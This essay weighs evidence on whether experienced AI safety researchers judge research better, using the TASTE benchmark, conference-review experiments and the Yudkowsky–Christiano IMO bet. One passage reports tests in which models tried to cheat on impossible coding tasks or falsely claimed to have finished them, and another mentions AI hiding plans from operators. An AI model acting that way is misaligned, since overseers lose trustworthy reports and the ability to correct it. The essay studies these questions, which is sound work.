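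Predicting results could teach judgment nearly as well, but only to researchers who record their predictions. Tetlock's experts remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been. A researcher who relies on memory will probably do the same, and will remember many surprising results as expected. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on finished research projects they have not seen. The same method would work on people. Junior and senior researchers could read the designs of unpublished experiments, predict the results and then compare scores, which would directly measure any difference in predictive skill between the two groups.

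A researcher can be good at predicting results without knowing what they mean. Researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see whether it harms people, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or models deliberately trained to misbehave. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they are all wrong. A researcher who had correctly predicted all ten results would have learned nothing about that assumption.

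A researcher choosing between projects has the same problem as Hogarth's personnel manager, because they see how the chosen project turned out but not how the others would have done. A senior researcher's favourite idea may also attract more staff and computing power, which are the equivalent of the excellent mentor. If the project then succeeds, the researcher may credit the idea for results that came from the extra resources. Conversely, someone whose first attempt at a method went badly may never try it again, and so never discover that a second attempt would have worked.

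Researchers also have few cases to learn from. One who completes two projects a year has twenty after a decade, while a poker player can see twenty hands in about an hour. Researchers disagree, too, about which projects counted as progress. Bowkis and colleagues list steering research, which is close to what Leike calls research taste, among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Experience probably helps somewhat with choosing projects, especially with seeing that an experiment is badly designed or too expensive. There is much less reason to think it helps with choosing between whole research programmes.

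Feedback is poorest on whether a method will work on systems smarter than people. Bowkis and colleagues observe that researchers can reliably test their methods only on systems weaker than people, which often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. Accurate feedback from these systems may not apply to more capable ones, which might hide their intentions. Optimists take encouragement from each well-behaved model, but it gives pessimists who expect trouble only from stronger systems little reason to change their minds. Neither side gets much feedback on how those stronger systems will behave, which is where they disagree.

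Most sciences can be wrong for a while without serious consequences. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and this did little harm before Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe way to correct such errors. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. They make this argument about research done by AI, but it applies to human researchers too. Even after twenty years of work, researchers will have learned little about a question if the first clear evidence of the answer might be a catastrophe.

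### How much of alignment is normal science

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work partly inspired the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, is more hopeful about a large part of the field. In 2025 he divided research by how people can evaluate it. Much alignment work is empirical, and he thinks it resembles ordinary biology or physics. Its results need interpretation, but an interpretation usually predicts the results of further experiments, so other researchers can test it. People have a good record of judging this kind of science. Experiments and proofs help much less with conceptual research, such as work on overall strategy or on how a future system might go wrong, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith considers their record at this fairly weak, partly because they go on disagreeing for so long.

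One critic replied with an example from neuroscience. Two methods of measuring how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers gave results of about one millisecond and about ten milliseconds. Repeating either experiment would have given the same result. The critic thought that one of them was not measuring what the researchers believed, and suspected that some alignment experiments have the same fault. Carlsmith answered that once someone proposes such an explanation, researchers can test it. The critic agreed that researchers can usually check for an error once someone points it out, but said that no test can show that nothing else is missing.

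Carlsmith seems right that empirical alignment work can correct many of its mistakes. But physics and biology owe their good records to whole communities, which replaced bad ideas over decades, partly by recruiting new people. An individual physicist could keep believing in the aether for life. So a field can learn from experiments without its most senior members becoming the best judges. The critic's point matters more for individuals, who get feedback mainly on mistakes someone thought to look for.

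Carlsmith also allows for formal methods, which helps explain Christiano's example of the mathematician with excellent hunches about theorems. Mathematicians do get the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, because a proof either works or fails. A theorist such as Kosoy can therefore develop good judgment about which theorems are true. But proving more theorems does not show whether they describe the systems that companies build.

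### How capable models have changed the feedback

Advances in AI have changed which alignment questions researchers can test. For most of the field's history, someone who wondered whether an AI system would deceive its makers could only reason about it or experiment on very simple programs. Carlsmith points out that some of these once-theoretical ideas can now be tested. Researchers can count how often models misbehave. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Anyone who had predicted those rates could have checked the prediction as soon as the results appeared.

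This makes years in the field a poor measure of practice. A researcher who started in 2022 and has run experiments every week since may have had more predictions confirmed or refuted than one who started in 2005 and worked for well over a decade before such models existed. If some researchers are better than others at predicting how present models behave, their skill may depend more on time spent with the models than on seniority, and some junior researchers may predict better than famous theorists.

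Researchers can also make their learning environment kinder. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a simulated random process play out many times, and their judgments became quite accurate on problems that people usually get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could do something similar for alignment. One team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with the help of other agents. The reviewers would get a clear answer on a task that normally gives none, although they would be practising only on errors that someone knew how to plant.

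More experienced researchers are therefore likely to be better at programming and at predicting experiments on present models. They may also be better at choosing projects, though probably only slightly. They probably do not have better intuitions about how systems far more capable than people will behave, and these intuitions matter a great deal in the disputes between Yudkowsky, Christiano and their colleagues. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and a senior researcher can also offer an explicit argument, which other people can check step by step. Long experience may help with finding such arguments and knowing the replies to them, but once a researcher has written one down, a careful newcomer can examine it without relying on the researcher's years in the field.

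## How often safety researchers agree on the same research proposals

In 2026, Baig and colleagues measured agreement among AI safety researchers in a way that was close to fair. To build TASTE, their benchmark of research judgment, they asked ten researchers to score the same proposals without seeing one another's scores. Nobody had picked the proposals for being controversial. On a first reading, when two researchers each preferred one of two proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

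### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

None of the ten was a senior researcher. They had between six months and four years of experience and came from the MATS research fellowship and Constellation, an independent research centre. Their scores show how much people agree early in their careers, but not whether people like Christiano and Yudkowsky judge proposals well. Testing whether agreement changes with expertise would also require scores from senior researchers.

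An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues gave it 93 real proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme and had it work out what questions might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own, and the model then wrote new proposals in response to the questions. The final set had 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and each described a project that two people could do in about four months.

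Four researchers read the proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (the work of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had about six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about twelve minutes per question before both members revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This was a good choice because it avoided counting deference to a partner as agreement.

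The task may have been unusually hard. AI models had already cut 80 candidate proposals per question down to three, so the researchers were mostly comparing proposals of similar quality, and nearly three-quarters of their scores were a 2 or a 3. But the low agreement probably isn't due to the proposals being machine-written, because researchers also agreed only about half the time in a side exercise that compared reworded human proposals with model-written ones.

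### What discussion and filtering did

Baig and colleagues report that discussion, combined with counting only judgments made with strong confidence, raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49% over all judgments, a difference small enough to be chance. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgments made with strong confidence, but fell from 49% to 42% among those made with medium confidence and from 56% to 46% among those made with weak confidence.

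Discussion may have improved the confident judgments. Baig and colleagues found that averaging two partners' original scores did less well, at only 57%, and they conclude that talking added something the separate scores lacked. Discussion may also have changed which judgments counted as confident. Researchers restated their confidence after talking, so someone whose partner had exposed a weak point could drop from strong to medium, removing a doubtful judgment from the strong group. That would explain why the other groups got worse as the strong group got better. The nine-point rise could also be luck, since the strong group had only about 60 to 75 comparisons at each stage.

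The benchmark uses a much stricter filter. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Four researchers scoring three proposals for each of 45 questions can make up to 540 comparisons between proposals for the same question, but only 19 passed. To get more, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions, which added 147. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

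Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice on an estimated 77% of those 92 pairs. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each from researchers outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. They think this slightly understates agreement, because some researchers may score more generously than others. In a summary of the study, they also report 83% agreement where the same second researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers only 50 of the pairs.

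The 77% depends a good deal on a few proposals and a few people. Different ways of applying the ten-appearance limit give figures from 70% to 82%, and dropping the four most frequent proposals lowers it to about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferred choices and another supplied 27, while four of the ten supplied none.

The filter selected pairs by one researcher's confidence and scores, without looking at whether others agreed, but it still changes what the figure measures. The 53% is how often researchers agree on unfiltered pairs of proposals, while the 77% is how often others agree once one researcher is sure that one proposal is much better. Public debates over-represent what researchers dispute, and TASTE's final pairs over-represent what they agree on.

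### From agreement to accuracy

If two judges make independent errors and are equally accurate, the two-judge formula can be turned round to give their accuracy:

accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two researchers are equally skilled and judge independently, agreement of 53% implies that each picked the better proposal about 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% implies 80%, and 77% implies 87%. No level of accuracy corresponds to the 49% agreement found after discussion, because two such judges can fall below 50% only by chance.

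The 62% accuracy estimate is uncertain because, when agreement is close to 50%, a small change in agreement implies a large change in accuracy. With 370 comparisons, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere between 48% and 58%, which is consistent with accuracy anywhere from 50% (pure guessing) to 70%.

The other two figures, 80% and 87%, do not show that some researchers are right that often on ordinary proposals. Baig and colleagues compared the confident researcher with colleagues of any confidence. If those colleagues were right only their usual 62% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with them on only 62% of pairs, yet agreement reached 68% and 77%. Unless this was luck, the filter must have picked easier pairs, and it may also have picked better judges.

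The researchers' errors are probably not independent either. All ten belong to a small community and had read the same instructions to focus on areas where they could form preferences that an experienced researcher in that area would share. Anyone following this advice is partly predicting the profession's opinion, and the formula would then count the profession's shared errors as accuracy.

It also assumes that one proposal in each pair is better. Nobody carried out the projects, so the scores can't be compared with results. Some pairs may have no better proposal, only a choice between a safe project with a modest benefit and a risky one that might matter more.

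### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, summarise the disagreements, draw up a list of causes and assign each of 129 disagreements to one main cause. Differences of a few points between causes therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

| Main cause | Share | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Different priors, or expertise in different sub-questions |
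| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Different starting assumptions about what makes research good |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | None |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | Expertise in different sub-questions |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% | None |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | None |

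Nearly a quarter of the disagreements came from misreadings or confusing text, and these are weak evidence about anyone's expertise. But if discussion had mainly corrected these errors, agreement with the other pair should have risen overall, and it didn't. Partners may have corrected each other's misreadings but also persuaded each other of opinions that the other pair did not share.

Different expectations about facts are the largest single cause of disagreement, and they could reflect either unequal knowledge or different priors. A researcher who has spent a year on a technique may know how well it generalises, in which case a partner without that experience should defer. Baig and colleagues lean towards this explanation, since they recommend that future studies match researchers to their narrower areas of expertise. But some of the expectations concerned how future AI systems will behave,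 and nobody has worked with those systems. Two well-informed researchers can still start from different priors on such questions.

Disagreements about how much weight to give each criterion are harder to settle with evidence. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step that others could build on. The other researcher ranked it lower because it was not novel. They understood each other but kept their rankings. No experiment would show which of them was right, because they disagreed about what makes a good project, as people in a pre-paradigmatic field often do.

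The table has no row for the possibility that experience fails to improve judgment. Recordings of discussions are unlikely to reveal it, because a person whose hunch about a technique has no basis will still give a reason that looks like an expectation about facts.

Comparing more and less experienced researchers would be a better test, but Baig and colleagues identify the ten researchers only by number and don't give their years of experience. They do give each researcher's agreement rate. Before discussion, these rates ranged from 45% to 61%, which is no wider than chance would produce with so few comparisons each. The data therefore don't show that any of the ten had better judgment than the rest, though only a large difference would have been detectable. Even a breakdown by experience would have covered only researchers with up to four years of experience.

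### Agreement about arguments

Researchers may agree more about the quality of an argument than about which project to fund or which conclusion to believe. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) started from this idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected short texts defending positions on AI safety, decision theory, ethics, politics and other subjects, paired them with critiques, and rated each critique from 0 to 1. A critique can be strong even if the position it attacks is right. For example, four raters gave overall scores of 0.35, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.29 to one critique of approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like.

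To test the ratings, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. They agreed to change a rating only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed. On average, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it. Only three large disagreements remained: one about what a text meant, one about how convincing an imagined example was, and one about whether a position had already taken a critique's point into account.

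Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement about a critique's strength than differences over its conclusion did. Raters with opposite views on whether the conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. Senior researchers could likewise disagree about whether advanced AI will be catastrophic and still all be good judges of individual arguments.

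The test was easier than TASTE, though. The critiques ranged from worthless to decisive, so raters can agree on many of them without fine judgment. Everyone also took part in the same discussion, so the final figures partly measure how far a group of acquaintances moved towards one another's views. The ratings from before the discussion are better evidence, and were already fairly close. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

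Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, used a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings, as the main part of a score for AI models. They estimate from the experts' agreement that even an ideal model would score only about 85 out of 100 on this dataset. The score is a correlation multiplied by 100, as the research group Epoch AI explains, so 85 means a correlation of about 0.85 with the experts' average ratings, not that experts agree 85% of the time. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a model with that correlation would put two randomly chosen arguments in the same order as the experts' average ratings about 82% of the time.

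The rest of the index tests whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another and whether it can answer decision-theory questions that have right answers. A perfect model could score 100 on each of these parts, which together make up 40% of the total, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91. In August 2026 the best model scored 73.6. The index's standard for good judgment of arguments is mostly Emery Cooper's, because she rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Other raters' agreement with her is reassuring, but several are her colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

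### Reviewers at machine-learning conferences

Reviewers outside AI safety also show low agreement about the quality of research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who repeated the experiment in 2021, report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers. In both years, each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

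The 2021 NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, the same figure as for TASTE's final pairs, but the two figures are not directly comparable. NeurIPS rejects most papers, so two committees choosing at random, at the usual acceptance rate, would agree on about 65% of them, mostly on rejections. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement each group closed.

| Judgments | Agreement | Expected by chance | Distance from chance to perfect agreement |
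|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE, all judgments before discussion | 53% | 50% | 6% |
| TASTE, strong confidence after discussion | 68% | 50% | 36% |
| TASTE, final 92 pairs | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 77% | 65% | 35% |

On ordinary cases, the NeurIPS committees did much better than the safety researchers, but they had advantages. Each committee combined the opinions of several reviewers, who read finished papers with results and could question the authors. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half the variation in scores reflected a quality that reviewers agreed on and half was personal opinion. Under their model, two individual reviewers would put two random papers in the same order about two-thirds of the time. That is still better than 53%, but conference submissions probably vary in quality much more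 than TASTE's proposals did.

Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak work than at choosing among good work. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no relation between accepted papers' scores and their citation counts. Rejected papers with higher scores did get more citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the 2021 experiment suggests the same thing. Each committee chose between 25 and 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation, but they agreed on only three. Senior area chairs and the conference's programme chairs made those choices, so involving more senior people did not produce agreement on the best papers.

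Many of the disagreements were also less serious than they sound. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs about papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. In 48% of the answers, the chairs called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. They sided with their own committee in 45% and with the other committee in only 7%. A similar survey of TASTE's researchers might have found that many of their opposite preferences were nearly ties.

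Alignment's lack of shared standards is only part of the reason its researchers disagree about projects. Machine learning has plenty of experiments and measurable results, and its reviewers still disagree about which papers are best. Even co-authors who ranked their own joint papers in 2021 disagreed roughly a third of the time.

### Whether senior reviewers do better

*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020) compared novice reviewers with established ones at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues asked graduate students and recent graduates, most with little or no record of publishing or reviewing, to review one unpublished paper each, and 134 did. They invited the 52 who wrote the best reviews to join the conference's reviewers, and gave them examples, reminders and a senior researcher to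 consult.

The conference's meta-reviewers, senior people who each oversee about 20 papers, rated the reviews on a scale from 1 to 3. The novices' reviews averaged 2.26 and those of the 3,012 regular reviewers averaged 2.08, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. The novices' reviews were also two-thirds longer, and the novices updated 61% of them after the authors replied, compared with 43% for the regular reviewers. The novices rated their own expertise slightly lower than the regular reviewers did.

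This doesn't show that inexperience makes people better reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues chose the novices for writing good reviews and then helped them, but did neither for the regular reviewers. Nearly all the novices came from five leading American universities, and an invitation to review for ICML probably motivated a student more than someone who had done it for years. The meta-reviewers also judged how good the reviews were, not whether they recommended the right decisions, and even a long, careful review can recommend the wrong one.

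The experiment is evidence that good reviewing does not take many years to learn, because students who were chosen on one trial review and given some mentoring overtook the regular pool of reviewers. Testing people on the task identified good reviewers, most of whom the usual requirements, such as earlier publications, would have excluded.

The earlier evidence that Stelmakh and colleagues review is mixed. NeurIPS recruited about a third of its 2016 reviewers by asking authors to volunteer, and 70% of these volunteers were doctoral students. In their scores, the volunteers agreed with other reviewers about as well as the organisers' own picks did, though they were slightly harsher about unclear writing. Other studies found that junior reviewers are more critical than senior ones, and one concluded that graduate students seemed unable to give very useful comments. Experience may well improve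 reviewing on average, but the ICML result suggests that a short test of someone's reviewing predicts the quality of their reviews better than the length of their career does.

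## The takeoff dispute and what a settled forecast can show

The takeoff dispute should be a good test of senior researchers' judgment, because it concerns dates and quantities that people can check. In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about it in long written conversations that several other researchers joined, and looked for events they would give different odds. They found one clean bet, which Yudkowsky won in July 2025. He deserves credit for winning, but less than it might seem.

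### Gradual and abrupt takeoff

Christiano had stated his view in measurable terms. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. If Christiano was right, people would live through several years of unheard-of growth before AI changed the world beyond recognition.

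Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly weaker one that is already very valuable, mainly for speeding up research, especially AI research. The expected profits would attract money and people years in advance, and crowded fields tend to improve steadily. He expected big leaps mainly in neglected fields.

Yudkowsky thought the economy could keep growing by about 5% a year until the day AI killed everyone. He argued that a system with 95% of the necessary technology need not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Some abilities also matter only when they are complete. An AI that can hide only 95% of its plans from its operators has a reason to behave well until it can hide all of them and act. He also expected regulation to keep half-capable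 systems out of housebuilding and medicine, so they would have little effect on the economy.

Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make AI systems useful, so their usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might develop differently from human intelligence, not that it would develop smoothly.

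Ajeya Cotra, another researcher in the conversations, came closest to identifying their crux, the question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. It concerned how long each AI system would need to turn itself into a superintelligence without human help. Both men thought that GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, would never manage it. Christiano expected the first systems that could do it to need a very long time, and later systems to need steadily less, perhaps half as long each year. Yudkowsky expected the answer to go from never to something quite short. They agreed that a system needing two years would come before one needing two hours, but disagreed about whether it would come more than two years before, which would give people time to learn from it.

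### Why they struggled to find a bet

Yudkowsky's view implied little about the years before the threshold. He expected world output to stay on trend, as most people did, and otherwise thought the future mostly hard to predict. Christiano was willing to bet on almost any question about AI and expected to do better than Yudkowsky in nearly every category. But his most confident predictions were about fields far larger and more crowded than any part of AI was in 2021. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he suggested an event to bet on, he learned that the present world differed too much from the one Christiano's theory described.

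Yudkowsky named developments that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano did not expect the first at all, and expected the second only after people had faced the danger from AI. They did disagree about whether the economy would double over a four-year period before the end of the world, but this was a poor subject for a bet because Yudkowsky could hardly win until the world was about to end, when the money would be of little use to him.

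They also disagreed about what past events showed. AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Yudkowsky thought so large a jump should have surprised Christiano. Christiano estimated that its successor, AlphaZero, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, but he did not count the jump against his view because few people had worked on Go programs before. Yudkowsky suspected that people had looked back and chosen a measure of playing strength that made progress look smooth. Both theories easily fit the example, since Christiano's allowed jumps in neglected fields and Yudkowsky's allowed them anywhere, without predicting when.

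A smaller dispute did produce a concession. In November 2021, Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that had learned Atari games from about two hours of play. He said that if the reports were right, it falsified Christiano's view of present-day AI. The improvement over the previous method turned out to be perhaps fourfold, and Christiano estimated that the two years before had brought gains of about twofold and fourfold. DeepMind soon published similar results, so a small outside team had not left it behind after all. Yudkowsky granted Christiano a point and admitted he had been too quick to believe exciting news. Neither man had stated a probability beforehand, so nobody can say how much the result should count in Christiano's favor.

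### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school-age students attempt six very hard problems over two days. Christiano set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI system built before that year's contest would reach the gold-medal standard under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem, which his rules usually took to be the sixth, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

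Christiano said in advance how an AI winning a gold medal would change his views, which forecasters seldom do. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He would also suspect that he was overconfident in his forecasts generally. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, he would change his views in the same direction, but by less.

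He also said that the bet mostly tested one intuition about how hard it is to build machines that prove theorems, which he had never worked on. Few people had worked on the subject and there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so he thought a gold medal would reveal little about whether crowded fields progress smoothly. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about many things that mattered more, but they could not turn any of them into a bet.

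In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems but not the sixth. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the score needed for gold. Contest officials graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the prediction market on the bet had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

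Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals taught little about what AI could do. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the problems for difficulty. The contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 he rated five between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50, a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. Earlier AI systems had already solved problems rated 30 and 40, so the 2025 models solved five problems that were easier than those and failed one that was harder than any AI had solved. Epoch AI thinks the real achievement was reliability, since both models wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap and had only one attempt to submit each.

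An unusually easy set of problems may have helped Yudkowsky win, but Christiano had allowed for this, pointing out that AI systems would get four chances and that one year's problems might well suit them. The gold cutoff also falls when the problems are harder, so the same models might have earned gold in an ordinary year.

Epoch AI's argument also applies mainly to people who had followed AI up to the summer of 2025. They learned little from the medals because they already knew models could solve problems of medium difficulty. Christiano made his forecast more than three years earlier, when such a model would have been a big surprise. The result is therefore weak evidence of a sudden advance in July 2025, but better evidence that Christiano had underestimated progress since 2022.

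The result is weaker evidence about whether progress is abrupt. Google's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, though with more time than contestants get. Going from silver to gold in a year looks like fast improvement rather than a sudden jump. Christiano had planned to worry more about a hard takeoff if an AI won gold, because that would suggest progress depended more on directed engineering than on the smooth growth of general systems. But the winning models were mostly general-purpose, with extra training and hours to work on the problems, so his reason only partly applied.

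### What one bet is worth

We can score two forecasters against each other by dividing the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave. If each forecaster stands for a theory, this is a likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the result was under one theory than under the other. Its base-2 logarithm is the score in bits. Each bit doubles the odds in favour of the forecaster who gave the result the higher probability.

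| Result | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano |

If the bet is a fair test of their wider views, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Someone who had trusted Christiano three times as much as Yudkowsky should still prefer Christiano, by three to two. These changes are probably too large. A commenter objected that neither man had thought hard about the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead of 2. Christiano largely agreed, and moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote.

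Yudkowsky's win was also the rarer result. Even if his 16% was exactly right, Christiano would win 84% of such bets and collect a little each time. Yudkowsky's average gain per bet would be:

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits

The two men found one bet in months of discussion. Odds of 20 to 1 that one of them is the better forecaster correspond to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of evidence. At 0.05 bits per bet, reaching those odds would take roughly 87 independent bets. If Christiano's 8% was exactly right, he would gain about 0.04 bits per bet and need roughly 106.

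The number is so large because 8% and 16% are close together. If one person had said 10% and the other 90%, and 90% was the right probability, each bet would provide about 2.5 bits of evidence on average, and two would usually be enough. Christiano said he would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion, with his own probability nearer 50%. A few questions on which they sharply disagreed would have provided more evidence than dozens like this one about which of them judges AI better.

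The bets must also be independent. Suppose the two men had made 87 bets about AI's scores in mathematics, programming and science, all due in 2025. The same improvements in training would probably have decided most of them, so a run of wins would have provided only as much evidence as a few independent wins.

### How other forecasters did

Many more people made forecasts in a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI or another possible cause of catastrophe. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the forecasts that had come due with the outcomes. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad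 by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The superforecasters had given the result AI achieved a 9.3% chance, and the experts 21.4%.

Christiano's forecast looks better when compared with those of the experts and superforecasters. His 8% was close to the experts' figure, and it beat the superforecasters' 2.3% by 1.8 bits, nearly twice the margin by which he lost to Yudkowsky. The superforecasters had also seen some months more of AI progress. So although Christiano lost the bet, he had expected more from AI than a group selected for its forecasting skill, and both men's years of thinking about AI may have helped them.

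The tournament also gives some evidence on whether good short-range forecasters can be trusted about catastrophe. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. After three years of results, the institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, which leaves no clear reason to give extra weight to either the worried or the unworried. Many of the short-run questions were about other subjects, such as climate and nuclear weapons, so they were only a rough test of insight into AI. A joint project between the two sides in 2023 also had trouble finding near-term questions whose results would favour one side.

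More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected more progress than most people did, but he still predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

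Both exercises suggest that knowing about AI helps people forecast it, whereas Tetlock's study of political experts found that extra knowledge soon stops helping. But people who work on AI may also have been inclined from the start to expect fast progress, as company leaders have obvious reasons to. When progress is fast, someone who always expects it will look skilful on every question. If AI had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would probably have done better than the experts. Testing for real skill would require questions on which AI did worse than people expected, as well as the many on which it did better.

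### What progress in 2026 shows

The strongest recent evidence about takeoff comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which investigated whether Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from August to October and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

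These findings are less certain than they sound. The index behind them covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers must rely on METR's judgment. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about that.

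The finding surprised even people who follow the subject. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The evidence for acceleration comes partly from unreleased models, so someone who looked only at released ones could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. Outsiders and insiders may disagree about takeoff simply because they have seen different data.

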